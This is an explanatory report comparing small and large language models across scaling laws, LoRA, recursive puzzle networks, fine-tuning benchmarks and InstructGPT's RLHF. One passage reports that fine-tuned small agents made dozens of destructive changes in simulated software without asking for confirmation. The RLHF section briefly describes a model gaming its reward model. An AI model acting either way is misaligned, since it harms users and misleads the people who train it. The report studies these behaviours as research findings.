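Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. Their formula keeps the three terms from Hoffmann's team but lets the constants depend on the number of experts, E:

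L = c + m(E) / N^μ(E) + n(E) / D^ν(E)

N now counts only active parameters, and c is the loss that no model can avoid. In these models the router sends each token to a single expert, so E = 1 means an ordinary dense model. The table shows the best use of a budget of 10²² operations.

| Experts | Best number of active parameters | Best number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion |
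| 4 | 15.8 billion | 105.4 billion |
| 8 | 14.4 billion | 115.8 billion |
| 32 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion |

All the models in the table take the same amount of compute to train, and the loss falls from top to bottom. The best model with 32 experts trains on about 55% more text than the best dense one. With 10²⁰ operations of training compute, it trains on 2.6 times as much text as the dense one.

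Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group reached the same conclusion in *Towards Greater Leverage*, using a separate set of more than 300 models. For a budget of 10²⁰ operations, their formulas give an optimal training set of 22 billion tokens for a dense model and 34 billion for a mixture of experts. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that when a smaller share of the experts is active, the optimal total parameter count rises, the optimal active parameter count falls, and the loss falls at every budget. With computation fixed, a model with fewer active parameters must train on more tokens.

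These results describe how to train a model with the least computation, and a developer who is short of text could choose differently. Ant Group's team also trained a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture with 17.5 billion, of which 0.85 billion were active, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture ended with a slightly lower loss and slightly better test scores, with less than a seventh of the computation. This is strong evidence that the mixture saves computation, but both models used the same amount of text.

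A dense model with all 17.5 billion parameters active would have made better use of that text. By Hoffmann's formula, it could have matched the 6.1-billion-parameter model with roughly a third of the tokens and about the same training compute. When text is scarce but memory is not, a dense model is therefore a better choice, by that formula, than a mixture-of-experts model with the same total number of parameters.

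By contrast, *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) concludes that mixtures of eight experts use data about 16.37% more efficiently than dense models and can match them with fewer tokens. The paper doesn't show how it arrived at that number, but it matches the gap between two fitted exponents: 0.590 for mixtures is 16.37% larger than 0.507 for dense models. These exponents describe how fast the best model size grows with the compute budget, so their ratio doesn't measure how much text either kind of model needs to reach a given loss.

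The exponents are also in doubt. In Wang's fits, the best amount of training text grows more slowly with the compute budget for mixture-of-experts models than for dense models, while in Tian's it grows faster. Both teams find that a mixture-of-experts model reaches a lower loss than a dense model for the same computation.

### Can a mixture of experts fit on a small computer?

A mixture-of-experts model can be small in total, even though all its experts must be held in memory. Ludziejewski's team trained a dense model, a two-expert model and a four-expert model, each with 1.1 billion total parameters and the same compute budget. The mixtures ended with lower losses than the dense model and needed 36% and 61% fewer operations per token. They also trained on more text, because having fewer active parameters reduced the computation needed for each token. The team's rule of thumb is that a mixture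 with E experts, for E up to eight, beats a well-balanced dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens. For example, a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 8 billion tokens would do worse than a two-expert model of the same total size trained on 16 billion.

This works only while the extra text helps more than the active parameters that a mixture gives up to train on it. When memory is fixed and the training budget grows, even a dense model trains on so much text that more of it adds little. The team calculated the best number of experts for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, assuming two bytes per parameter and 16,000 tokens of text being processed. It is 16 for a training budget of 10²¹ operations, four for 10²², and one, a dense model, for 10²³. By the 6 × N × D rule, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations to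 pretrain. If the law holds that far beyond the models the team trained, developers of small models have mostly passed the point where a mixture would be the better choice. Ludziejewski and colleagues expect that smaller, more numerous experts, like DeepSeek's, would improve the results for mixtures.

### Mixtures suffer more from repeated text

A developer short of text might repeat it. In Qin's experiments with dense models, the limit was about four passes for small models and fewer for large ones. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, tested whether mixtures tolerate repetition as well as dense models do. They trained both kinds of model with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters on about 20 tokens per active parameter, and varied how much of the text was repeated.

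The dense models began to get slightly worse at eight passes over the text, and the mixture-of-experts models at four. With fresh text, the mixtures did better than dense models with the same number of active parameters. They kept that lead up to 16 passes but had fallen behind by 32. The pattern was nearly the same for web pages, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles.

The damage from repeating training data depended on total parameters. Repetition hurt a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as it hurt mixtures with 80 million active parameters and between 158 million and 244 million in total. A mixture's capacity to memorize is proportional to its total parameters, even though it uses only a fraction of them for each token.

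Jha and colleagues traced part of the problem to the router. A tenth of the way through training, about 60% of a fixed set of test tokens already had the same top expert as at the previous check, and by the end more than 95% did. Each expert therefore receives the same small share of the text on every pass through the data, and can memorize it.

*Dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, greatly reduced the damage. With strong dropout, the mixtures beat dense models even at 64 passes. Dropout did not stop the router from settling early, but it made the model less dependent on any single expert. Weight decay, which had helped a lot in Xu's experiments, made no measurable difference, though the two teams may have tried different strengths. No method made repeated text as good as fresh text.

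A mixture-of-experts model needs less data in one narrow sense. Trained on fresh text, it reaches a lower loss than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, so it could match that model with fewer tokens. However, it needs several times more memory, and the advantage disappears if the developer has to repeat the text many times.

### LoRA: training a small add-on

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, applies to fine-tuning. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called *weight matrices*. Full fine-tuning changes every number in them. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

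W′ = W + γBA

γ (gamma) is a fixed scaling constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. At *rank* 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplied together, they give a full 4,096 by 4,096 correction, but they contain only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or one for every 128 in W. B starts out as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins to change it.

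LoRA mainly saves memory during training. Fine-tuning every parameter requires storing several extra numbers for each one, often at higher precision, and usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the model. LoRA needs these extra numbers only for A and B. It also cuts computation by about a third, because the program doesn't have to calculate updates to W.

LoRA also reduces the memory needed to run many narrow tasks. At rank 16, the add-on for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 44 million parameters. A company with 20 tasks could keep one copy of the model and 20 add-ons in memory, about 9 billion parameters in total, instead of 20 full copies with 160 billion.

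However, the finished model is no smaller, since it still uses every original parameter for every answer. The developer still had to pretrain the base model on trillions of tokens.

### Why fewer trained parameters need not mean fewer examples

The number of trained parameters doesn't determine how many examples fine-tuning needs, so training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million doesn't necessarily reduce the requirement. Developers routinely fine-tune billions of parameters on a few thousand examples, because the pretrained model already handles language and the examples only have to show which behaviour the developer wants. In the invented bank from the first section, the model needs enough messages to learn to tell a complaint about a card from a question about one, and restricting the size of the correction doesn't supply that information.

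Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, using two public datasets, one of instructions and one of reasoning problems. It tested LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for every setup, since LoRA works best at a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA with a high enough rank reduced the loss at the same pace as full fine-tuning and reached the same final level, so it learned no more from each example.

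At low ranks, learning followed the same curve at first and then slowed, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines attributes this to the add-on running out of capacity. It estimates that each parameter stores about 2 bits and each token of text carries about 1 bit of new information. At those rates, a rank-16 add-on for the 8-billion-parameter model could memorize roughly 90 million tokens. The bank's 5,000 messages, at 100 tokens each, total half a million. Memorizing the text also takes more capacity than learning the task, so most narrow tasks should fit easily.

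LoRA matches full fine-tuning only under certain conditions. It has to be applied to the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the parameters. When the company applied it only to the attention layers, the results were worse, even with about the same number of trained parameters. In a test with 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA also fell behind when each training step averaged over many examples, whatever the rank. Other researchers agree that it does worse than full fine-tuning on very large datasets, closer in size to those used for pretraining.

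Reinforcement learning needed even fewer trainable parameters. Thinking Machines trained models on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The company attributes this to how little the model learns from each attempt, which is at most about one bit, for whether the answer was right. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 add-on for the 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters. By the same argument, this kind of training uses many attempts because each one may run to thousands of tokens but provides about a thousandth as much information per token as a worked example.

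### Small networks that run in loops

The most extreme claims for small models with little data came from networks that reuse their parameters. Their main test was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and applies it to a new grid. Sapient, a Singapore company, published its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. HRM has 27 million parameters and learned from about a thousand puzzles, with no pretraining text and no human feedback. Sapient reported that it solved 41% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. Kellogg (2025) noted that this beat o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

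HRM drafts an answer grid, then decides whether to stop or run the draft through the same network again. Within each round, a slow module and a fast module take turns updating a shared internal state. Sapient compared the two modules to planning and detailed work in the brain.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI test, reports in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that HRM solved 32% of 100 puzzles that are not available online. A model that had only memorized the public puzzles would have scored about 10% or less, so this is a real result for such a small network. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, HRM solved 2%.

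ARC Prize then removed or replaced one component at a time and scored each version on the public puzzles. The two modules mattered little, since an ordinary network of the same size scored within about 5 points. The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one round of revision during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Most of that gain came from training with the loop, as models trained with many rounds scored more than 15 points higher even when they were limited to one round for answering.

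HRM's "thousand puzzles" were 960 puzzles, each of which Sapient turned into up to 1,000 variants by rotating and flipping grids and swapping colours, so the model trained on hundreds of thousands of variants. This method relies on the researchers' prior knowledge that rotating a grid doesn't change the kind of rule behind it. ARC Prize found that 300 variants per puzzle worked nearly as well, and that even 30 came close.

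HRM also trained on the example pairs from the 400 puzzles it would be tested on, though not on their answers. This is allowed, because a person solving a puzzle sees those examples too. When ARC Prize left out the other 560 puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of HRM's ability came from training on the test puzzles' examples. The network receives only a grid and a number that identifies the puzzle, and during training it learns which rule belongs to which number. It therefore has to be trained again before it can attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training set. ARC Prize's run on 100 puzzles, including training, took more than nine hours and cost about $1.48 per puzzle.

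Later in 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model replaced HRM's two modules with a single network of 7 million parameters. Its paper, *Less is More*, reported 45% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on those of ARC-AGI-2, ahead of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. ARC Prize gave the paper its first prize for papers that year. A different system won the contest for scores, with 24.0% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

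The Tiny Recursive Model has the same limits as HRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy fell to zero when researchers replaced a puzzle's identifying number with a blank or a random one. Having the model solve 1,000 variants of each puzzle and vote on the answer added almost 11 points, and the model reached most of its accuracy after the first pass through the loop.

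Unlike mixtures of experts and LoRA, these networks reduced both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. They could do so because the puzzles have exact answers, require almost no outside knowledge and can easily be varied to make more training examples. Sorting customer messages lacks the last two advantages, since it requires knowledge of the language and a sentence can't be rotated to make a new example.

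Their lead over large models was also brief. In 2026, ARC Prize introduced a third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver has to explore unfamiliar interactive environments over many moves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where HRM had scored 2%.

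## On which narrow tasks do small models match large ones?

Most of the narrow tasks that companies want to automate involve text, unlike the puzzles that recursive networks solve. On several of these text tasks, fine-tuned models with a few billion parameters or fewer have matched or beaten models with hundreds of billions, most of which were only prompted, not fine-tuned for the task. The tasks include sorting messages, extracting names, choosing software tools and writing proofs that a computer can check.

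### Classification with a few dozen examples

In 2020, a much smaller model outscored GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks such as answering a yes-or-no question about a passage. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 32 worked examples in its prompt, averaged 71.8. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, fine-tuned a model with 223 million parameters on 32 examples of each task, and it averaged 75.4.

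Schick and Schütze's method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), turns each example into text with a missing word, which the small model, ALBERT, had learned to fill in during pretraining. For a yes-or-no question, the input is the passage, the question and "Answer: ___", and training makes the right word more probable. They wrote several such patterns for most tasks and trained models on each. These models then labelled up to 20,000 unlabelled examples, and a final classifier was trained on those labels. The method worked about as well without the unlabelled text.

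A 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 trailed the full-size model by 17 points on SuperGLUE's development questions, while ALBERT, fine-tuned on 32 examples with PET, slightly beat the full-size model. Fine-tuning on 32 examples therefore helped about as much as making the model 500 times larger, although ALBERT also differed from GPT-3 in its design and pretraining. But 32 examples were far from enough to master the tasks, since an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the full training sets averaged 89.3.

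RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each, allows a wider comparison. These are scores from its leaderboard in September 2022.

| Method | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| T-Few | 11 billion | 75.8 |
| Human baseline | | 73.5 |
| SetFit, larger version | 355 million | 71.3 |
| PET | 235 million | 69.6 |
| SetFit, smaller version | 110 million | 66.9 |
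| GPT-3, prompted | 175 billion | 62.7 |

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduced T-Few. For each task, T-Few learns only a few lists of numbers that strengthen or weaken signals inside the network, and it is trained to make right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. The underlying model, T0, had already been fine-tuned on labelled datasets for many other tasks, so the 50 examples per task understate how much labelled data went into the result.

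*Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) introduces SetFit, which gets more out of each label by training on pairs of sentences. It fine-tunes an embedding model, of the kind used in retrieval, to move the vectors of two sentences closer together if they share a label and further apart if they don't. Eight labelled sentences make 28 different pairs. A simple statistical classifier then learns which vectors go with which label.

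The choice of method matters most when labels are scarce. With eight examples per category, the SetFit model averaged 62.3 across five datasets, while a model three times its size averaged 43.0 with ordinary fine-tuning. With 64 examples per category, the scores were 75.3 and 69.7. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the available data reached 84.8.

### Tuned 7-billion-parameter models against GPT-4

*LoRA Land* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned ten open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on each of 31 tasks, training only a LoRA add-on each time. It compared them with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which received a short instruction and at most one example.

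The best tuned small model for each task averaged 75.6 out of 100, against 66.1 for GPT-4. Picking the best model after the test overstates the small models' advantage, since a company has to choose one in advance. But Mistral-7B alone averaged 73.2 and beat GPT-4 on 26 of the 31 tasks. The table shows ten of the tasks. Some scores are the percentage of correct answers, and others measure how closely the output overlaps with a reference text.

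| Task | Training examples available | Best tuned small model | Prompted GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting Reuters articles by topic | 13,625 | 47.9 | 1.4 |
| Classifying legal documents | 17,000 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| Finding names in text | 14,041 | 98.9 | 74.2 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 7,473 | 56.9 | 37.3 |
| Finding chemicals and diseases in text | 5,228 | 97.2 | 89.0 |
| Judging sentiment as positive or negative | 67,349 | 96.1 | 94.2 |
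| Sorting customer-support calls | 1,245 | 100 | 100 |
| Writing database queries | 56,355 | 89.8 | 90.9 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 99,842 | 58.9 | 77.4 |
| Python programming (HumanEval) | 75,197 | 43.3 | 82.9 |

Some of the small models' largest leads over GPT-4 are probably due to the short prompts. GPT-4 scored 1.4 on Reuters articles, which suggests that it didn't write its answers in the expected form. It scored 37.3 on GSM8K, although Microsoft's phi-3 team recorded 78.1 for the weaker GPT-3.5. Zhao's team deliberately kept the prompts simple so that every model was tested under the same conditions, but a company using GPT-4 would have put more work into them.

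GPT-4 won six tasks, two of them by about a point or less. Its clear wins were on Python programming and MMLU, where even 75,000 or more training examples did not make up for the small models' lack of general ability and knowledge.

Preply's grammar model shows that tuned small models can still beat a prompted frontier model in 2026. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), which covers 13 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on customer-support tasks, suggests that size matters less beyond a certain point. Before fine-tuning, the smallest Qwen3 model averaged 31.7 across one group of four scores, and the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 48.7. Doubling the size to 8 billion parameters added only 2.9 points.

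### Choosing tools and working as an agent

An assistant connected to thousands of software tools has to pick the few that a request needs, but its input can't hold all their descriptions. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to do this in three steps. The model splits the request into parts, a keyword search finds up to 15 candidate tools for each part, and the model picks one of them. A request counts as a success only if the model picks every correct tool and no others.

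The team trained the models on about 20,000 requests. The models first imitated worked solutions written by Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model with 402 billion parameters. They then went through reinforcement learning over about 307,000 attempts, with rewards that a program calculated from the list of correct tools. A choice earned a reward if it was exactly right, and a plan earned more if each of its parts led the search to rank a different correct tool near the top. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 20.5% before training to 36.2% after imitation and 41.5% after reinforcement learning.

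Maverick was also the large model in the comparison. The team prompted it in several ways, and the table gives its best result on each test. The small model was trained only on ToolBench G3.

| Test | Tools to choose from | Tuned Qwen3, 8 billion | Prompted Maverick, 402 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | 1,419 | 41.5% | 30.6% |
| ToolBench G2 | 11,474 | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| Gorilla | 43 to 907 | 29.9% | 16.0% |
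| CRAFT | 180 to 525 | 69.0% | 47.9% |
| TaskBench | 23 to 40 | 72.8% | 80.6% |

Some of the lead on ToolBench may come from learning which tools its creators tend to count as correct, since an exact-match test marks reasonable alternatives wrong. That can't explain the results on Gorilla and CRAFT, which use different collections of tools and need only one tool per request. Maverick won on TaskBench, where requests need several tools in an unfamiliar field. Zhou and colleagues suggest that dividing up a request takes some knowledge of the field. But TaskBench has only 103 requests, so Maverick's lead amounts to eight requests.

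The gap between the two models is also smaller than Maverick's total size suggests. Maverick is a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion parameters for each token, about twice as many as the small model, and it was 18 months old when the study appeared.

In a 2025 position paper in favour of small models, Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia estimated how much of an agent's work such models could do. They listed why each of three open-source agent programs calls a large model, and judged which calls a specialised small model could handle. They estimated 40% for Open Operator, which automates web browsing, 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They assigned routine code, templated messages and repeated click sequences to small models, and left complex planning and unexpected situations to large ones. These percentages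 are informed guesses, because they did not replace any calls and measure the outcome. The calls left to large models may also decide whether the whole job succeeds.

*Davinci-Tool* (2026) reports that a trained small model beat a much larger one on one benchmark of multi-step work but trailed it on another. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations in which the model also operates software, training raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 32.5 to 74.6. The prompted Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, scored 58.5. On the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the same training raised the small model from 15.4 to 33.9, still below the large model's 43.5.

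Long tasks are hard for small models partly because errors accumulate. Suppose one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 99.5%. The difference is barely noticeable on a single step, but if a task takes 50 steps and any error ruins it, the first model finishes 36% of tasks and the second 78%. Agents can sometimes notice and repair mistakes, which narrows the gap, but repairing mistakes also takes ability.

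### Proofs that a computer can check

In formal mathematics, a model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. The checker provides both the test score and a training signal, so nobody has to grade the proofs.

In the summer of 2025, a team led by Princeton researchers released Goedel-Prover-V2. Its 8-billion-parameter version solved 84.6% of miniF2F, a set of 244 competition and textbook problems, with up to 32 attempts at each. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, had solved 82.4% with the same number of attempts. The Princeton team trained its model on problems of gradually increasing difficulty and taught it to revise failed proofs using the proof checker's error messages.

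This win is stronger evidence than most because DeepSeek had also trained its model specifically to write proofs. But the lead is only about five problems, and DeepSeek's model reached 88.9% with 8,192 attempts. That model is built on DeepSeek-V3, so only about 37 billion of its parameters are active for any one token.

Larger systems soon did better. The same summer, ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which can use far more computation on each problem, solved nearly all of miniF2F and more than half of PutnamBench, a harder set of problems from an American undergraduate contest. The best Goedel model, with 32 billion parameters, had solved about 13% of PutnamBench. By late 2026, the largest models were producing computer-checked proofs of theorems mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades.

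### Chess

Chess seems to offer the clearest case for specialisation. General-purpose language models often attempt illegal moves, while Stockfish, a program that only plays chess, can run on an ordinary computer and beat the best human players. In the O'Reilly article *When Smaller Models Win*, Rosenblat (2026) uses this contrast to argue for small specialised models. Rosenblat also trained a 15-million-parameter language model from scratch on a desktop computer, and it correctly predicted 27% of human players' next moves. The article doesn't give a larger model's score on the same positions, so the experiment shows only that such a model can be trained with little computing power.

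A better comparison comes from Marcus (2026), the developer of a chess-training website. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* describes Chessbook-1, a 199-million-parameter model that predicts the move a human would play. Marcus tested it on 30,000 positions from games played after all the models had finished training. On Marcus's own 100-point scale for predicting moves, it scored 96, against 99 for Allie 2.0, a chess model with 5.6 billion parameters. Chessbook-1 was better at playing at a chosen level of skill, scoring 81 to Allie 2.0's 48.

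Other results give little information about language models. Princeton's Queen, with 4 billion parameters, has a chess rating of 2697 Elo, which is grandmaster level. But Queen contains a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which has a rating of 2987 by itself. Without that network, Queen's rating fell to 514 and it lost all 32 of its games, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

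### When the larger model is trained too

In a few of these comparisons, both a smaller and a larger model were trained for the task, and the larger one usually does better. Each test in the table has its own scoring method, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Smaller trained model | Larger trained model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human chess moves | 96 (199 million) | 99 (5.6 billion) | 28 |
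| Proofs, miniF2F | 84.6 (8 billion) | 88.1 (32 billion) | 4 |
| Choosing tools, ToolBench G3 | 37.6 (1.7 billion) | 41.5 (8 billion) | 5 |
| Classification, RAFT | 71.3 (355 million) | 75.8 (11 billion) | 31 |
| Customer-service agent, τ²-bench | 74.6 (8 billion) | 88.2 (30 billion) | 4 |
| Function calling, fourth version | 33.9 (8 billion) | 62.8 (30 billion) | 4 |

In some rows, the models differ in more than size. SetFit and T-Few use different training methods, for example, and the chess models come from different developers. Still, the larger model leads by only 3 to 5 points in the first four rows, even when it is about 30 times larger. On the two agent tests, a model four times larger leads by 14 and 29 points.

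Zhao and colleagues also found that larger models did consistently but modestly better. Their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models beat 2-billion-parameter ones on 29 of 31 tasks. For a company with a simple classification task, a gain of a few points may not justify the cost of the larger model.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

A fine-tuned model can do well on a test and still fail on inputs that differ slightly from its training examples. One cause is *shortcut learning*, in which a model picks up a superficial pattern that gives the right answers in training but not elsewhere.

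*Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with compass directions. For example, if you walk south along the east shore of a lake, the lake is to your west, but if the shore is an island's, the sea is to your east. The test has 5,760 questions, built from six templates about lakes, parks, roads and islands.

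Without fine-tuning, Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered 4.4% of the questions correctly, which is worse than guessing among eight directions. With 400 examples in the prompt, it answered 20% correctly. After fine-tuning on a random 78% of the questions, it answered all the rest correctly. But when fine-tuned on just one of the lake templates, it solved nearly every question about lakes, parks and roads and none about islands. It had learned to give the direction opposite the shore, which is always wrong for questions about the sea.

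The random split hid this weakness because every template appeared in both the training and test sets. When the researchers withheld all questions containing "north-east" or "south-west" from training, accuracy on those questions was only 33%.

Andreakis and colleagues then wrote training questions with more varied wording and included conflicting cases like the lake and the island. A version trained on 107,520 questions scored 99.91%, and its five errors all involved the word "unicycling". After another round of additions, the model scored 100%. However, they had designed the additions by studying its mistakes on the same 5,760 questions, so the perfect score doesn't show how it would handle a seventh template.

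Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to take harmful actions in unfamiliar situations. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes small models that learned to operate simulated software. Training raised the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3's success rate to 99% on tasks like those in the training set, and by 41 points on a separate set of shopping tasks. But on the shopping tasks, the trained model also made 45 destructive changes without asking for confirmation, up from one before training. The 3-billion-parameter Falcon3 went from 2 to 39. Some of the increase may be because the untrained models rarely got far enough to do damage. Another training method nearly eliminated the violations, but did so by making the models call tools less often.

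### How many examples does a task need?

A developer can answer this question by labelling a batch of examples, fine-tuning, testing and repeating until the score stops improving. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, did this for 30 tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and between 50 and 5,000 examples. Some tasks needed only 50 examples to reach most of the possible improvement, while others hardly improved until they had hundreds. Most levelled off by 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The model's score before fine-tuning did not reliably predict which tasks it would learn quickly.

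The method estimates how many labelled examples a task needs by using only 32 of them, without fine-tuning the model. The model first reads up to 2,500 unlabelled examples, and the developer labels 32 of the 10% it is least confident about. For each of these, a program calculates the *gradient*, a list of how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error on that example. If the gradients of different examples point in similar directions, learning from one example helps with the others, so the task should need few examples. If the gradients conflict, it should need many.

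The program measures the similarity of each pair on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and takes the median, s. For the Llama model, the fitted formulas are

A = 0.310 + 0.545 × s

f = x^((1 − A) / A)

f is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieves, where 0 is its score before fine-tuning and 1 is human-level performance or the best observed score. x is the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, from 0 for one example to 1 for 5,000. A is the average height of the curve, so a high A means the model learns the task quickly. The table gives the predicted number of examples for three values of s. The average across the 30 tasks was 0.21.

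| Median similarity, s | Examples for 70% of the improvement | Examples for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 | 3,400 |
| 0.21 | 700 | 2,600 |
| 0.50 | 180 | 1,600 |

Going from 70% to 90% takes at least twice as many examples in each row, and almost nine times as many for the easiest task. A bank with 5,000 labelled messages would have enough to reach 90% in all three cases.

The estimate is rough, but it saves work. Developers who used it to reach 90% would have labelled, on average, about 700 more examples than necessary and run one extra round of training. Labelling 5,000 examples at the start would have wasted about 2,600, and adding examples in steps would have taken five extra rounds. The constants differ between model families, so developers have to refit them for each new model.

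The method fails on some tasks because adding examples does not bring the model close to human level. After 10,000 examples, the Llama model was still below 75% of human performance on MMLU and on a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, both of which require knowledge of many separate facts. Zhao and colleagues likewise found no significant link between the number of training examples and the benefit of fine-tuning across their 31 tasks. Once a developer has a few thousand examples, the kind of task seems to matter more than the amount of data.

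### What the successful tasks have in common

Small models do well mostly on tasks where the input contains the information they need. A model that looks for disease names in a sentence, or picks one of 15 tools from their descriptions, doesn't have to recall much. MMLU, where GPT-4 easily beat the tuned models, requires knowledge that isn't in the question.

Small models beat prompted large models by the most on tasks with arbitrary conventions. GPT-4 was only 2 points behind the best small model at judging whether a text was positive or negative, but on the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19 it scored 31 and the small model 84. Those tweets have five possible labels, including "extremely positive" and "positive", and only the annotators' decisions show where one ends and the other begins. A small model can learn that boundary from thousands of labelled tweets, but a short instruction can't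 convey it. A large model could learn it from the same examples, so the small model's advantage tends to disappear when both are trained on the task.

The tasks on which small models match large ones also require few decisions that depend on one another. Each part of a ToolBench request needs one tool and no result from another part, so a mistake in one part doesn't cause mistakes in the others. Formal proof is an exception because a proof can have many dependent steps, but the checker catches every error and the model can try again.

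Finally, the training examples have to cover the kinds of input the model will receive in use. That is easier for a model that processes support calls or legal documents, since a company may already have thousands of them, than for an agent that has to respond to unpredictable websites or customers.

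## How much human feedback do models still need?

Most small models that did well on narrow tasks learned from labelled examples, lists of correct tools or a program that checks proofs, rather than from human judgments of their answers. In 2022, though, human judgments allowed a small model to beat GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Developers have since found ways to do without most kinds of human feedback on a given task, but the AI industry as a whole spends more on human feedback every year.

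### How InstructGPT learned from people

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a base model to write the kind of answer people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The company used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts were requests customers had typed into OpenAI's website.

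The first step used demonstrations. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these pairs.

In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the contractors produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

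In the third step, the team trained a *reward model*, a 6-billion-parameter network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the contractor will choose A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the contractor's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B, so a surprising choice shifts the scores more.

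The last step was optimisation. The fine-tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts, for which nobody had written or ranked any answers, and the reward model scored each attempt. An algorithm called PPO then made high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained only to please the reward model can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the team subtracted a penalty:

objective = r − β × log(P / P₀)

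P is the probability the model being trained gives to its answer, P₀ is the probability the model from the first step gives to the same answer, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The team also mixed in ordinary pretraining text, because RLHF had lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests of reading and translation.

Once contractors have ranked a fixed set of answers, the reward model can score any number of new ones without more human rankings. It doesn't always predict people's choices correctly, but people also disagree with one another. The contractors agreed on 73% of comparisons. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time.

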